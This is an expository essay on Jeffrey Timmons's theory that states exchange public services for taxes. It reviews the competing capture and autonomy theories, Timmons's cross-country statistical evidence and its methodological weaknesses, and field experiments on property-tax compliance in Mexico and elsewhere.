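# Jeffrey Timmons's fiscal contract: taxes exchanged for public services

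## The claim that states serve the people who pay for them

A fiscal contract is an unwritten exchange in which a state provides services and the people who want those services comply with its taxes. In *The Fiscal Contract*, published in the journal *World Politics*, the political scientist Jeffrey Timmons (2005) used the idea to explain why some governments provide health services and secure property while others do neither. He argued that governments serve the groups that pay for them, so the state provides more of the services poor people need most where the poor pay more tax, and protects property better where the rich pay more.

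People die because of the differences between governments. *The fiscal contract* (2003), Timmons's summary of his dissertation, cites a World Health Organization estimate that $66 billion a year of well-targeted spending in developing countries could save about 8 million lives a year by 2015. Most poor countries have limited public services and low taxes. James Robinson of the University of Chicago describes this pattern in Africa, where states collect a smaller share of national income than richer countries do and citizens lack basic public goods, so higher taxes might well leave people better off.

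The exceptions give some support to Timmons's argument. Jamaica, Chile, South Korea and some Eastern European countries typically collected two or three times as much as other developing countries from taxes that weigh on the poor, and they also provided more services. This would be surprising if heavy taxes on the poor were simply a way of exploiting them.

### Which taxes fall on whom

A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and a progressive tax does the reverse. Sales taxes are the usual example of a regressive tax. Suppose a country charges 10 per cent on everything people buy. A family that earns 10,000 and spends all of it pays 1,000, or 10 per cent of its income. A family that earns 100,000 and spends 60,000 pays 6,000, which is six times as much money but only 6 per cent of its income.

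Ordinary people in developing countries often pay no income tax. Until shortly before Timmons wrote, Brazilians owed it only if they earned more than three times the country's income per head, and in Ecuador, Guatemala and Nicaragua the threshold was about ten times. He therefore measures regressive taxes by revenue from taxes on goods and services, and progressive taxes by the revenue he labels "capital". Other taxes are harder to classify. Workers and shoppers bear payroll taxes and tariffs only to the extent that employers and importers can pass them on, which varies by country. Economists have reached no consensus on who bears property taxes.

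Official accounts also leave out part of what poor people contribute to public services, such as a week spent digging a drainage ditch. In *Informal Taxation*, Olken and Singhal used household data from ten developing countries to study contributions to local public projects outside the tax system, often made as labour. Richer households gave more in total but less as a share of income, and these informal taxes were more regressive than the formal ones.

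### Three accounts of who benefits

State-capture theory holds that whichever group controls taxing and spending makes other groups pay for what it wants. In a democracy that group may be the poor. A few very large incomes pull the average above what most voters earn, so most voters stand to gain when the state taxes the rich and spends on everyone. The group may equally be the rich, since small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

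There is evidence for capture theory. Timmons grants that left-wing and right-wing parties spend and run the economy differently. They differ less in how they tax. He cites Geoffrey Garrett, who found more regressive taxes in countries with strong left-wing parties and powerful unions. If those parties had captured the state for workers, one would expect them to shift the tax burden onto other groups.

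State-autonomy theory starts from the ruler's control of force. Taxpayers are many and scattered, and each would rather let someone else take the risk of protesting. A ruler with police and a tax office can collect from whoever is easiest to reach and spend the money on an army, a palace or loyal followers. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), worked out what follows if a government raises as much revenue as it can. The theory also applies to a kind ruler, who might tax city merchants because they keep good books and vaccinate villagers because they fall ill. Either way, knowing who paid would not help predict who benefited.

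In the contract view, the ruler wants money just as much, but force is probably an expensive way to collect it. People hide income, keep two sets of books, delay payment and plead poverty. Catching them requires inspectors and courts, and inspectors take bribes. At some point, giving taxpayers a reason to pay costs less than forcing them.

| View | Who pays | Who benefits | Expected pattern across countries |
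|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Groups without control of the state | The group in control | Taxes on the rich go with services for the poor, or the reverse |
| Autonomy | Whoever the ruler can tax most easily | Whomever the ruler chooses | No link between who pays and who benefits |
| Contract | Groups that want something from the state | The same groups | Taxes on the poor go with basic public services; taxes on the rich go with protection of property |

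Basic public services here means the services that matter most to poorer people, such as immunization and public health care. Protection of property means how safe owners are from seizure and how well courts enforce their claims. The capture and contract views disagree most about a state that taxes its poor heavily. On the capture view, the poor there have lost a political fight, whereas on the contract view the state provides them with services in return for their taxes.

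### Bargains with people who can move their wealth

The contract view has two main sources. One is *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985), a short formal article by the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien. They argue that a government seeking revenue may do well to bargain with the citizens whose assets it wants to tax. It defers to their policy preferences, and they become more willing to pay. Citizens with more mobile assets can get a better bargain.

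The argument begins with a ruler who needs money and wants to pursue his own policies, such as a war. Owners of wealth have policy preferences too, and they can move their wealth out of his reach if they dislike what he does. He therefore loses revenue when he ignores them, and the loss is greatest when he ignores those who can move the most wealth. If he values the lost revenue more than the policy, he gives way.

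In a hypothetical example, a king taxes merchants and landowners at 10 per cent, and each group holds wealth of 500. The merchants want peace and the landowners want war. If the king keeps the peace, he collects 50 from each group. If he fights, the merchants ship 200 of their goods abroad, and he collects only 30 from them. He still collects 50 from the landowners, because they cannot move their land. Peace therefore brings him 20 more in revenue than war, and he gains no revenue by pleasing the landowners. The merchants thus gain influence over policy, while the landowners are the safer target if he later needs to raise taxes.

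In the working-paper version, Bates and Lien say their model can predict who will bear a new tax and who will gain control of public policy. They based it on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe and thought it explained the limits of democracy as well as its origins. A parliament that grows out of bargains over taxes represents people with movable wealth.

*Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* disputes both of the usual historical precedents. It argues that the American colonists won representation by overthrowing the British government, not by offering taxes in exchange, and then drew on institutions and a language of rights much older than their revolt. It also finds no support in the European record for the idea that taxes were traded for representation. If that is right, the model loses its best-known illustration. Its logic survives, since a ruler can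 face owners of mobile wealth in any century, but it needs evidence from outside the history of parliaments.

### Paying by choice, with a penalty behind it

The other source is *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) by the political scientist Margaret Levi. In her account, rulers are predatory and take as much revenue as their bargaining power, the costs of collection and their concern for the future allow. The question is why such rulers would ever constrain themselves.

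Levi's answer relies on the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay, but the choice is only "quasi-voluntary" because the state punishes the evaders it catches. *Citizen Compliance*, a paper that draws on the book, explains that taxpayers choose to pay only if they expect rulers to keep their side of the bargain and other people to pay too, since, as Levi put it, "No one prefers to be a 'sucker.'"

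Both beliefs give a greedy ruler a reason to accept limits. People have little reason to trust a promise to spend taxes on clinics if the ruler can change his mind after collecting them. The promise is easier to believe, and people pay more readily, if a parliament controls the money or the law reserves the tax for one purpose. According to *The fiscal contract*, repeated broken promises had led to enormous tax evasion in Brazil, so successive governments, elected and unelected, gave up control over spending to raise more revenue. Taxes reserved by law for purposes such as health, education and pensions grew from under 15 per cent of central government revenue in 1960 to around half in 2000.

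Penalties matter even to honest taxpayers because they show that others will not get away with paying nothing. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) argues that people who think a government untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under coercion. People who think it trustworthy, meaning that it keeps its promises and treats them fairly, comply if they believe it will make free-riders pay as well. Only those who also think it legitimate, meaning that it has a right to rule by principles they share, comply without that assurance. Exchanging services for taxes earns a state trust but not legitimacy, so it still needs some force to make free-riders pay.

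Levi's research on military service also shows that whole groups can respond differently to the same government. In the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. The federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and the French speakers feared getting orders in a language that some of them did not speak. They also thought conscription was legitimate only if Canada itself was invaded. A state may have to satisfy such groups separately.

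### A repeated game with each group

Timmons built his model on that possibility. The state plays a game repeatedly with each group of citizens. In each round, the state either provides services or keeps the money, and the group either pays or evades. In a single round, both sides have reason to cheat, because the state would like to collect taxes without providing services and taxpayers would like services without paying. If both cheat, they end up with no services and little tax, which is worse for both than an honest exchange. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

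Repetition can sustain the exchange. If each side thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, cheating risks retaliation. Timmons relies on a result by the game theorist Joel Watson, under which the chance of tit-for-tat can be tiny as long as both sides are patient enough. One side then cannot keep cheating the other for long. But if tit-for-tat seems unlikely and the players are impatient, bad services and widespread tax evasion can persist together.

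In a made-up example, a state that provides no services nets 60 in tax from some group after paying for enforcement. Services that cost 20 would raise that to 90, because people would evade less. The state would then net 70, so it provides the services even if it doesn't care about anyone's health. It does so only because they bring in more than they cost. If they cost 35, or if better enforcement let the state net 75 without them, the group would get no services.

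In the same example, whether the state keeps the bargain depends on how patient its ruler is. Once people are paying 90, the state could cancel the services and keep the whole sum for a year, gaining 20. If taxpayers then stopped cooperating for good, it would fall back to 60, which is 10 less than it would have kept under the bargain, in every later year. A ruler who expects to govern for decades therefore keeps the bargain, but one who values next year's money at less than two-thirds of this year's does better to break it. A president who fears a coup within months may well be in that position.

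The illustration also shows a gap between the model and the claim that payers receive most of the benefits. The group gets back only 20 of its 90 as services. Taxpayers who bargained hard could raise that to nearly 30 before the state preferred to return to force, but the state could have taken the other 60 by force anyway. Payers get most of their money back only where force alone would raise little.

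Timmons argues that states can make separate deals with rich and poor because the two groups want different things. He cites American survey data in which 57 per cent of the poorest 15 per cent favoured government health insurance, against 29 per cent of the richest 5 per cent. Poorer respondents also wanted more state ownership of industry and more control of prices, both of which cut into property rights. Because different taxes reach different people, a state can act as a discriminating monopolist, a sole seller that offers each kind of customer a different deal, as an airline does with business travellers and tourists. In his account, the poor pay sales taxes and get clinics, while the rich pay taxes on capital and get courts that protect it. Spending the rich group's taxes on clinics would give the rich less reason to pay, which limits redistribution.

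Timmons simplifies the model a great deal by assuming that each game is independent of the others. A state that has won the loyalty of the rich can use their taxes to hire police and force more money out of the poor. Epidemics also spread between neighbourhoods, so rich people have their own reasons to pay for vaccination. *State capacity, reciprocity and the social contract* (2020), a later formal model of voluntary compliance, gives common interests a central role in building a culture in which people pay taxes willingly. If willingness to pay does depend on shared interests, a state that treats rich and poor as separate customers may be weakening the willingness it relies on.

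The model needs several conditions to hold at once. Collecting taxes by force alone must be costly. There must be some chance that taxpayers respond to how well the state performs, and both sides must care enough about the future. Groups must want different things, and the state must be able to tax each group separately. Taxpayers must also overcome free-riding, since a public clinic stays open whether or not any one person pays. *The fiscal contract* relies on social pressure and tax morale, people's inner willingness to pay, to solve that problem. It offers one piece of evidence that fear isn't the only reason people pay. Given American penalties, a purely calculating taxpayer would report no income, but hardly anyone does that.

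Timmons wrote in a footnote that every outcome of the game can be stable under "fairly reasonable conditions", so he was making "an empirical bet" on the conditions that favour exchange. The theory shows only that a greedy state could serve those who pay. Whether states do so is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Timmons found the predicted pattern in about ninety countries, but Brockmeyer, Garfias and Suárez Serrato, in *The Fiscal Contract up Close*, found that new public infrastructure in Mexico City did not change property tax compliance.

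A recent proof states the ruler's choice more generally. In *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025), an elite divides revenue between public goods and transfers. Write α for what a unit spent on public goods is worth to the elite and θ for what a unit of transfers is worth. Both kinds of spending also raise the revenue the elite can collect, public goods in proportion to α and transfers in proportion to σθ, where σ is a fraction. The strength of that effect is κ. The elite chooses public goods when

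α / (1 − κα) ≥ θ / (1 − κσθ).

The elite provides public goods whatever κ is if α is larger than θ, and never provides them if α is no larger than σθ. Between those limits, its choice depends on the effect on revenue. For example, with α at 0.8, θ at 1 and σ at 0.5, an elite that would rather have transfers switches to public goods once κ reaches 0.5. This adds the elite's own tastes to the reasoning of the 60-and-90 illustration and shows when those tastes outweigh the effect on revenue.

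### Leverage for people who cannot leave

Timmons agrees with Bates and Lien that rulers make concessions to win taxpayers' cooperation, but they differ over what taxpayers can threaten. Bates and Lien focus on the threat to leave, which gives more leverage to people whose assets are easier to move. A labourer with no savings has almost nothing to take away, so a ruler can tax him and concede nothing. Timmons focuses instead on the threat to stay and not pay. Evasion by one poor family costs the state almost nothing, but evasion by millions costs a great deal, so rulers could have reason to serve even people who cannot leave.

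The difference is smaller in the countryside than in the city. Bates and Lien describe people who use the market to defect from the state that taxes them. A farmer can do this without moving, by growing food for the family instead of a taxed export crop or by selling that crop across the border. The urban poor have fewer ways to avoid taxes because they must buy their food.

It is less clear than it appears in the model that poor people can withhold payment. The regressive taxes that Timmons measures are taxes on goods and services, which the shopkeeper sends to the tax office. The customer files no return and may never face a decision about whether to pay. To withhold the tax, she has to buy from a stall that does not charge it or agree on a cash price without a receipt. That is easy where street markets sell most of the food but hard where supermarkets do. By the model's logic, a state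 therefore has less reason to offer poor people anything in return as it gets better at collecting sales taxes.

Low expectations further weaken poor people's position. Levi reports that badly served rural people often trust their government more than people with fairly decent services do, apparently because they expect less of it. A government can satisfy a group that asks for little without spending much. Poor people may still get clinics by voting for them, but then their leverage comes from sharing control of the state, which fits capture theory rather than Timmons's account of taxes exchanged for services.

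## What Timmons found in about ninety countries

Timmons compared about ninety countries at several points between 1975 and 1999 to test whether governments serve the people who pay taxes. He measured each central government's revenue from goods and services, from "capital" and from all other sources as shares of national income (GDP), and checked whether these shares were linked to public health and the protection of property. He also followed social spending from 1975 to 1995 in eighteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

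Timmons measured basic public services by public health spending, infant mortality, life expectancy, and the shares of children immunized against measles and against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. He left out education because he doubted that poor people want it especially strongly. He measured the protection of property using ratings by the Heritage Foundation, an American free-market think tank, and a measure of how much formal procedure courts require to collect on a bounced cheque or evict a tenant.

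Because rich countries tend to have healthier children and collect more tax, Timmons controls for income per head, as well as land area, population, the share of people living in cities and how democratic the country is. Central government accounts also omit what states and cities collect. When Timmons dropped federal countries, about a quarter of the observations, the results barely changed. In federal countries alone, the links were somewhat weaker and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

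### What each group wants and pays

The test works only if poor people especially want health services and rich people especially want secure property. For health, the evidence is the American survey described earlier, in which the poorest were about twice as likely as the richest to favour government insurance. The gap is large, but it concerns insurance rather than vaccination, and data from one rich country are weak evidence of what people want in ninety countries.

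The argument also requires that we can tell who pays from the type of tax. The high income-tax thresholds in Brazil and Guatemala support this for Latin America, but in the OECD ordinary employees pay income tax too. If the "capital" category includes income tax, as the use of those thresholds suggests, much of the revenue in that category in rich countries came from people who were not rich.

The two kinds of revenue are only weakly correlated, at about 0.3, so the two taxes can at least be distinguished statistically. Countries that tax their poor heavily do not generally tax their rich lightly.

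### Taxes on goods and the survival of children

Where revenue from goods and services was one standard deviation higher, infant mortality was between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical country lies from the average. On the 1995 figures, a country with 28 infant deaths per 1,000 births would instead have between 21 and 25. Life expectancy was a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation higher, or about one to two years.

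Timmons gives a starker comparison in the summary of his dissertation. In 1975, a country that raised the most from regressive taxes would have had 24 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and a life expectancy 6.1 years longer than a nearly identical country that raised the least. Raising the most from progressive taxes went with no fewer infant deaths and a life expectancy 6.7 years shorter. Total revenue made no difference. Few countries lie at either extreme, but the pattern counts against the idea that the poor get clinics by making the rich pay for them. It also counts slightly against the contract view, which predicts that taxes on the rich should have no effect on these services rather than a harmful one.

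Taxes explain only a small part of the differences between countries in infant mortality and life expectancy. The regressions account for about 80 per cent of the variation, and the revenue figures contribute at most 5 percentage points of that.

A table for 1995 in Timmons's online supplement, covering 59 countries, shows how firm the individual results are. Its row for goods and services says what goes with raising another 1 per cent of GDP from those taxes:

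- Infant mortality is 2.8 per cent lower.
- Public health spending is higher by 0.10 per cent of GDP.
- People live about ten weeks longer.
- Immunization is 0.6 percentage points higher for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and 0.9 points higher for measles.

All five estimates point in the direction Timmons predicted. As a rule of thumb, an estimate should be about twice its standard error, a measure of statistical noise, before we stop suspecting chance. Only the measles estimate is that large, at 2.5 times its standard error. The ratio is 1.8 for infant mortality and 1.1 for life expectancy.

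One result in the same table fits the theory badly. Studies suggest that taxes on trade tend to be regressive, so under the theory the poor should get something in return. But an additional 1 per cent of GDP in trade taxes is associated with infant mortality about 6 per cent higher. Administrative skill might explain both results. A tariff needs a few officers at a port, whereas a tax on goods and services needs officials who can register shops and check their books. A state that can do that can probably also keep vaccines cold and clinics staffed, whether or not it has made a bargain with anyone. Income per head partly reflects this skill, but nothing else in the table measures it.

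Votes seem to matter too. According to the dissertation summary, democracies had lower infant mortality and higher life expectancy than other states with the same revenue. The link between regressive taxes and services held among democracies in general, but not in India or in democracies that later failed.

### Secure property and taxes on capital

The pattern reverses for property rights. Timmons estimates that in 1995 a country raising the most from progressive taxes scored about one point higher on the Heritage rating than a nearly identical country raising the least. That difference is roughly one standard deviation, larger than most of the effects on health. Neither regressive taxes nor total revenue had a systematic effect.

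Some scholars advised poor countries to adopt the English legal system because countries that have it protect property better. Timmons found that countries with the English system also collect more tax from capital, so in his view property owners there are paying for the protection.

Causation could easily run the other way, with secure property giving the state more capital to tax even if no ruler had ever offered protection in exchange for revenue. Owners who trust the courts invest openly, keep proper accounts and report a profit, rather than hiding their money or sending it abroad for fear of seizure.

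### Earmarked taxes in Brazil

Brazil fitted the statistics poorly. It taxed its poor heavily and raised more money than its services seemed to justify, so Timmons spent nine months there in 2002 to find out why. He attributed this to the earmarking described earlier, which let governments that had lost taxpayers' trust raise new money.

Two further findings support this reading. Poorer Brazilians paid a larger share of their income in tax, yet were the least cynical about public spending and the most likely to use public services. The Brazilian states whose tax receipts grew fastest also increased spending on health and education the most.

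The earmarks come closer than any other evidence from 2005 or before to showing a ruler making a concession for revenue, but they do not show that anyone then paid more willingly. A state with growing revenue can spend more on schools no matter who pays, and Timmons had left education out of his cross-country tests. The poor may also be content because they have the same low expectations that Levi found among badly served rural people.

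### Social spending in the OECD

In the rich countries, adding the revenue figures raises the share of variation explained by 60 percentage points or more. Governments rarely change pensions and benefits quickly, which complicates the calculation. This year's social spending depends mostly on spending in the previous two years, so a tax has a small effect at first that grows over time.

In the simplest version in Timmons's supplement, another 1 per cent of GDP from goods and services goes with 0.074 per cent of GDP more social spending in the first year. Next year's spending carries over 1.300 times this year's, less 0.381 times that of the year before. If the tax stays up, the extra spending reaches 0.17 in the second year and 0.27 in the third, and it settles at

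0.074 / (1 − 1.300 + 0.381) = 0.914.

In the long run, each extra dollar from these taxes is associated with about 91 cents more social spending. The same calculation gives 11 cents for "capital". The 91-cent figure is less exact than it looks because the divisor is only 0.081. If the two carry-over figures summed to 0.95 instead of 0.919, the result would be $1.48, and if they summed to 0.88, it would be 62 cents.

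### Whether the spending came first

Research on welfare states offers a different explanation for this link. Kato (2003), in *Regressive Taxation and the Welfare State*, argues that rich countries that set up effective regressive taxes while their economies were growing fast were better able to resist welfare cuts when they later ran deficits. Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004), which supplied the figures for social spending, observes that large welfare states rely heavily on taxes on consumption and labour, which slow growth less than taxes on capital. Garrett's finding that countries with strong left-wing parties tend to have more regressive taxes is also consistent with this explanation.

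On this account, a government first decides to spend a lot and then looks for a tax that can raise enough money. It taxes shoppers because they are less able than capital to leave the country. This would produce the same correlation as in the OECD data, but the poor would have won their benefits through elections rather than by withholding tax.

Timmons replied that tax systems are very hard to explain. He tried to predict each country's revenue in 1995 from its income, size, age structure, democracy, trade and the share of people living in cities. Across 86 countries, these traits explained 29 per cent of the variation in revenue from goods and services and 25 per cent for capital. Adding industry, fuel exports, federalism and presidential government raised both figures to about 45 per cent, though for only 53 countries, and still left most of the variation unexplained.

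The variation Timmons could not explain may still have a cause, because none of those traits measures how much a country's voters or parties want the state to spend. If that desire drives the choice of tax, its effect would be in the unexplained part. Timmons also reports that within the OECD, social spending was the best predictor of consumption taxes, with a correlation of 0.75, ahead of union membership at 0.64. One would expect this if spending came first.

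The standard remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes taxes but affects services in no other way. A sudden order from abroad to adopt a sales tax might work, if it came with no other reforms. Timmons found nothing suitable, so he fell back on using past values of the tax figures as instruments for later ones. The estimates supported his theory. An extra 1 per cent of GDP in taxes on goods and services was associated with infant mortality about 3 per cent lower, while capital taxes were associated with slightly higher mortality.

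Timmons misread the test of his instruments, and it remains unknown whether they were valid. The Hansen test assumes that the instruments are valid, and a p-value near zero is evidence against them. Timmons got p-values of 1.00 and concluded that he had to reject the instruments, but a value that high gives no grounds for rejecting them. It isn't evidence that they were valid either, because when there are many instruments relative to the number of countries, the test returns values close to 1 whether the instruments are good or bad. The infant mortality models used between 369 and 627 instruments for 127 countries, and the social spending models used more than 350 for eighteen countries.

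### Comparing each country with itself

Another way to account for a lasting national taste for welfare is to compare each country with its own average. Comparing Sweden in a high-tax year with Sweden in other years removes the effect of anything about Sweden that doesn't change. Researchers do this by adding a "dummy" variable for every country. When Timmons did so for the OECD, the difference between the two taxes shrank.

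| Version | Long-run social spending per extra dollar from goods and services | Per extra dollar from "capital" | p-value for the gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest controls | $0.91 | $0.11 | 0.03 |
| All controls | $0.76 | $0.29 | 0.08 |
| All controls and country dummies | $0.47 | $0.41 | 0.87 |
| All controls, country and year dummies | $0.69 | $0.42 | 0.36 |

The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05) only in the simplest version. With country dummies, taxes on capital also predict social spending, nearly as well as taxes on goods. In that version, the supplement gives the goods-and-services estimate two stars, for significance at the 5 per cent level, but the estimate is only 1.7 times its printed standard error, which warrants one star. With year dummies as well, the ratio is 2.8, which is enough for significance at the 5 per cent level.

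So the link between consumption taxes and social spending still holds, but the claim that each group gets what its own taxes pay for has much weaker support. These versions leave out Germany, and the remaining seventeen countries may be too few to show a difference that exists. Or governments may spend a large part of any new revenue on pensions and benefits, whoever it comes from.

Even a clear gap between the taxes would be hard to interpret, because revenue and spending have to add up. Carter and Cobham (2016), in *Are taxes good for your health?*, illustrate this with 3,000 imaginary countries that all spend half their budget on health. Each country raises its money from three sources, in shares of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. A standard regression estimates that each dollar from the smallest source adds 25 cents of health spending and each dollar from the largest adds 65 cents, although by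 construction the source of the money has no effect on how it is spent.

Timmons could say little about change over time outside the OECD. His data covered too few years, and countries changed far less than they differed from one another. His estimates also had serial correlation, in which one period's errors carry over into the next and can make results look more certain than they are. The evidence on basic services therefore comes mostly from differences between countries.

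Reeves, Gourtsoyannis and colleagues (2015), in *Financing universal health coverage*, used later data to study changes within 89 low-income and middle-income countries from 1995 to 2011. They found nearly the opposite. An extra $100 per person from taxes on income, profits and capital gains was associated with $16.70 more public health spending, while an extra $100 from taxes on goods and services was associated with no detectable increase. Consumption taxes were also associated with more deaths among infants and young children, perhaps because they make food and medicine more expensive.

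The finding on deaths is less of a challenge to the fiscal contract than it seems, because Reeves and colleagues held health spending constant when they estimated it, which removes the benefit that taxpayers are supposed to get in return. The finding on spending is a more serious challenge, but it depends on the data. Carter and Cobham repeated the work with better revenue figures that separate out money from oil and mining, and found no sign that taxes on goods harm health. Across 118 countries, a dollar of direct taxes, such as income tax, was associated with 16 cents of public health spending, and a dollar of indirect taxes with 8 cents. In the 41 countries with full data on resource revenue, both were associated with 13 cents. Carter and Cobham warn against treating any of these figures as causal.

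### Who pays a sales tax in a poor country

All of this assumes that taxes on goods and services fall on the poor. Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen (2022) dispute this for developing countries in *Informality, Consumption Taxes and Redistribution*. They used surveys of about 400,000 households in 32 countries that recorded where people bought each item. Poor families grow their own food or buy mostly from street stalls, markets and corner shops, which rarely pay tax. In Mexico, only 9.5 per cent of traditional shops reported paying any value added tax. Richer families buy more from supermarkets, which do pay it.

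In a country of average income in the sample, a single tax rate on all goods takes more than twice as large a share of income from the richest tenth of households as from the poorest tenth, if supermarkets pass the whole tax on to customers and stalls charge none. Stalls do raise their prices somewhat, because they buy taxed supplies. Bachas and colleagues found that when Mexico raised the tax in its border towns in 2014, about 16 per cent of the increase reached prices in traditional shops and 75 per cent reached prices in modern ones. After allowing for this, the share of income paid in tax is still 70 per cent higher for the richest tenth than for the poorest.

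This objection challenges the basis of the cross-country result. If a sales tax in a poor country is progressive, then more revenue from goods and services, together with more vaccination, means that better-off shoppers are paying for something the poor need most. Capture theory predicts that pattern where the poor control the state. The objection weakens as countries grow richer and supermarkets replace stalls, so it matters least in the OECD and most in the countries with the highest infant mortality.

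The one remaining defence of the contract view is that poor families pay at least some sales tax but no income tax when the threshold is high, so a state that relies on sales taxes still has more reason to care whether those families cooperate. This defence requires evidence that people pay more tax when the state serves them better, which national totals cannot provide.

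## Whether taxpayers really bargain with the state

If taxpayers and states make an exchange, people should pay more when the state serves them better, and people who are taxed should demand more in return. Researchers have tested both ideas with experiments on property taxes. These are easier to study than a tax hidden in the price of food because owners get a bill and the tax office records who pays.

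### Water pipes in Mexico City

Between 2009 and 2011, the Mexican programme Hábitat chose poor neighbourhoods at random for new infrastructure. Brockmeyer and colleagues followed 7,947 properties in 20 Mexico City neighbourhoods, 12 of them chosen for the programme. In those 12, Hábitat spent $141 per property, 3.7 times the average property tax payment. Most of the money went on water. Access to piped water rose by 12 percentage points in the chosen neighbourhoods, while coverage in the others was 76 per cent.

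Owners did not pay more tax in return. In neighbourhoods not assigned projects, they paid an average of 39 per cent of what they owed. In assigned neighbourhoods, they paid about 0.8 percentage points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is a gain of 2 points. But some assigned neighbourhoods never got their projects, and where the work went ahead, the data are compatible with a gain of nearly 4 points.

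Even a gain of 2 points would have brought in only about $2 more a year per property, so the programme would have taken around seventy years to pay for itself. A government interested only in revenue would not have laid pipes in these neighbourhoods.

Brockmeyer and colleagues interpret the result with a version of the 2020 model of voluntary compliance. The share of wealth that a taxpayer hides is

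n = (t − λ(G − R)) / p,

where t is the tax rate, p is the chance of detection, G is public goods and R is what politicians take for themselves. The taxpayer's willingness to return a favour is λ. Suppose t is 0.3, p is 0.5 and G − R is 1. A taxpayer with λ at 0.1 hides 40 per cent, and only 20 per cent if G − R doubles. A taxpayer with λ at zero hides 60 per cent either way. Brockmeyer and colleagues conclude that the city's non-payers are of the second kind.

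People who already pay might still stop if services got worse, which would give them some leverage. But in both groups, the share of tax paid fell from nearly 50 per cent in 2009 to about 25 per cent in 2012. Many owners had evidently stopped paying, or at least fallen behind, and better services did not slow the decline.

Perhaps owners did not connect the pipes with their taxes. In 2014 the city's finance ministry wrote to 80,000 people who owed property tax. Half of the letters stressed that the tax pays for local services, and the rest stressed fines and the risk of losing the property. In the Hábitat neighbourhoods, the letters about services raised the share of owners who paid something within 60 days by 5.1 percentage points, from a base of 12 per cent, and the letters about penalties raised it by 7.3 points.

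The first figure is weak evidence for a contract, because the letters about services also mentioned penalties. A better test is whether the letters worked best where the programme had just improved services. They seem to have worked slightly less well there, but 951 properties are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### Paved streets in Acayucan

An experiment in Acayucan, a city of about 85,000 people in the state of Veracruz, had a different result. The city had 56 projects for paving residential streets and money for about half of them, so it let researchers choose 28 at random. Fernández, Gonzalez-Navarro and Quintana-Domeque (2025), in *Local Public Goods and Property Tax Compliance*, compared the tax records of 752 properties from 2005 to 2012. Owners on the chosen streets became 4.8 percentage points more likely to be up to date with their property tax, from a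 baseline of 85 per cent.

Part of this effect may come from seeing the government at work elsewhere. Fernández and colleagues measured how much of the shortest route from each property to the main square ran along or past streets chosen for paving. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised compliance by 1.5 points. After accounting for this, the effect of having one's own street chosen was 3.2 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level.

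A household survey suggests that people changed their minds about the government. Among residents who had been dissatisfied with it, one standard deviation more paving along the route reduced dissatisfaction by 7.9 points. Residents who had been satisfied did not change their views, and the paving did not affect how people felt about living in Acayucan.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the cities. In Mexico City, owners in the assigned neighbourhoods were 1.5 points less likely to pay anything. This is 6.3 points below the simple estimate for Acayucan, a gap of about 2.4 times its standard error. However, the two studies measure payment somewhat differently, and 20 neighbourhoods is a small sample.

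Fernández and colleagues point out that the Mexico City study covered larger areas and combined several kinds of project. A newly paved street is also easier to see than a pipe and to credit to the right government. Acayucan's own government paved the streets and collected the tax, whereas the federal government paid for half of Hábitat. Before the work began, only 14 per cent of the Mexico City residents surveyed had heard of Hábitat.

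The cities also differ in why people pay. Acayucan rarely pursues unpaid property tax, yet 85 per cent of owners in the sample paid it, so fear of punishment can explain little of why they pay. Mexico City does threaten fines and seizure. Owners there who still don't pay have resisted both the threat and any sense of duty, and may be especially hard to persuade with services.

Some of Acayucan's owners may have paid their tax because they were thinking about selling. Paving raised the appraised value of land on the street by about 70 per cent, and an owner who sells must first settle recent unpaid tax. The study leaves out properties that changed hands, but it still includes owners who hoped to sell later. Plans to sell cannot explain the effect of paving along the route, which did not raise the value of people's land.

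The evidence from Acayucan supports the taxpayer's side of the contract more than the government's. Fernández and colleagues estimate that paving brought in about $7,500 of extra property tax in 2012, or just over a dollar for each of about 6,800 properties. About three-quarters of that sum comes from applying the estimated effect to streets outside the experiment. The extra revenue would give a government that wanted only money little reason to pave streets.

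### Promises tied to the tax

Neither Mexican experiment offered residents a bargain. They got their pipes or paving whether they paid tax or not, and nobody told them that future projects depended on payment. The repeated game in Timmons's model relies on such a condition, so the residents' failure to pay in return does not rule out a bargain. Still, a taxpayer playing tit-for-tat would have responded to these projects by paying tax.

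Other experiments come closer to offering taxpayers services in exchange for taxes. In Punjab, Pakistan, Adnan Khan and colleagues found that reserving part of the property tax for local services raised compliance by about 10 per cent. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the government also asked taxpayers which services they preferred. If taxpayers were bargaining, one would expect them to respond more to services they had chosen.

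The city of Santa Fe, Argentina, held a lottery for people who had paid their property tax, and the winners got new pavements outside their homes. Paul Carrillo and colleagues found that announcing the lottery persuaded very few others to pay. The winners later became about 3 percentage points more likely to pay on time, perhaps from gratitude or because the city had kept its word. Receiving the reward therefore had more effect than the prospect of it, although the prospect is what matters most in a bargain.

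Information about past performance may matter too. In Sierra Leone, Laura Montenbruck found that telling people about recently provided public goods raised tax payments by 20 per cent. Brockmeyer and colleagues suspect that the message improved people's opinion of the government, as paving seems to have done in Acayucan.

Corruption should have the opposite effect, since it raises R in the equation above. In *Revealed Corruption, Taxation, and Fiscal Accountability* (2015), Timmons and Francisco Garfias found evidence from Brazilian municipalities that people hold back local taxes when they learn that officials are corrupt. This response is closer to the threat in Timmons's theory than the response to a new water pipe is, because taxpayers are reacting to a broken promise.

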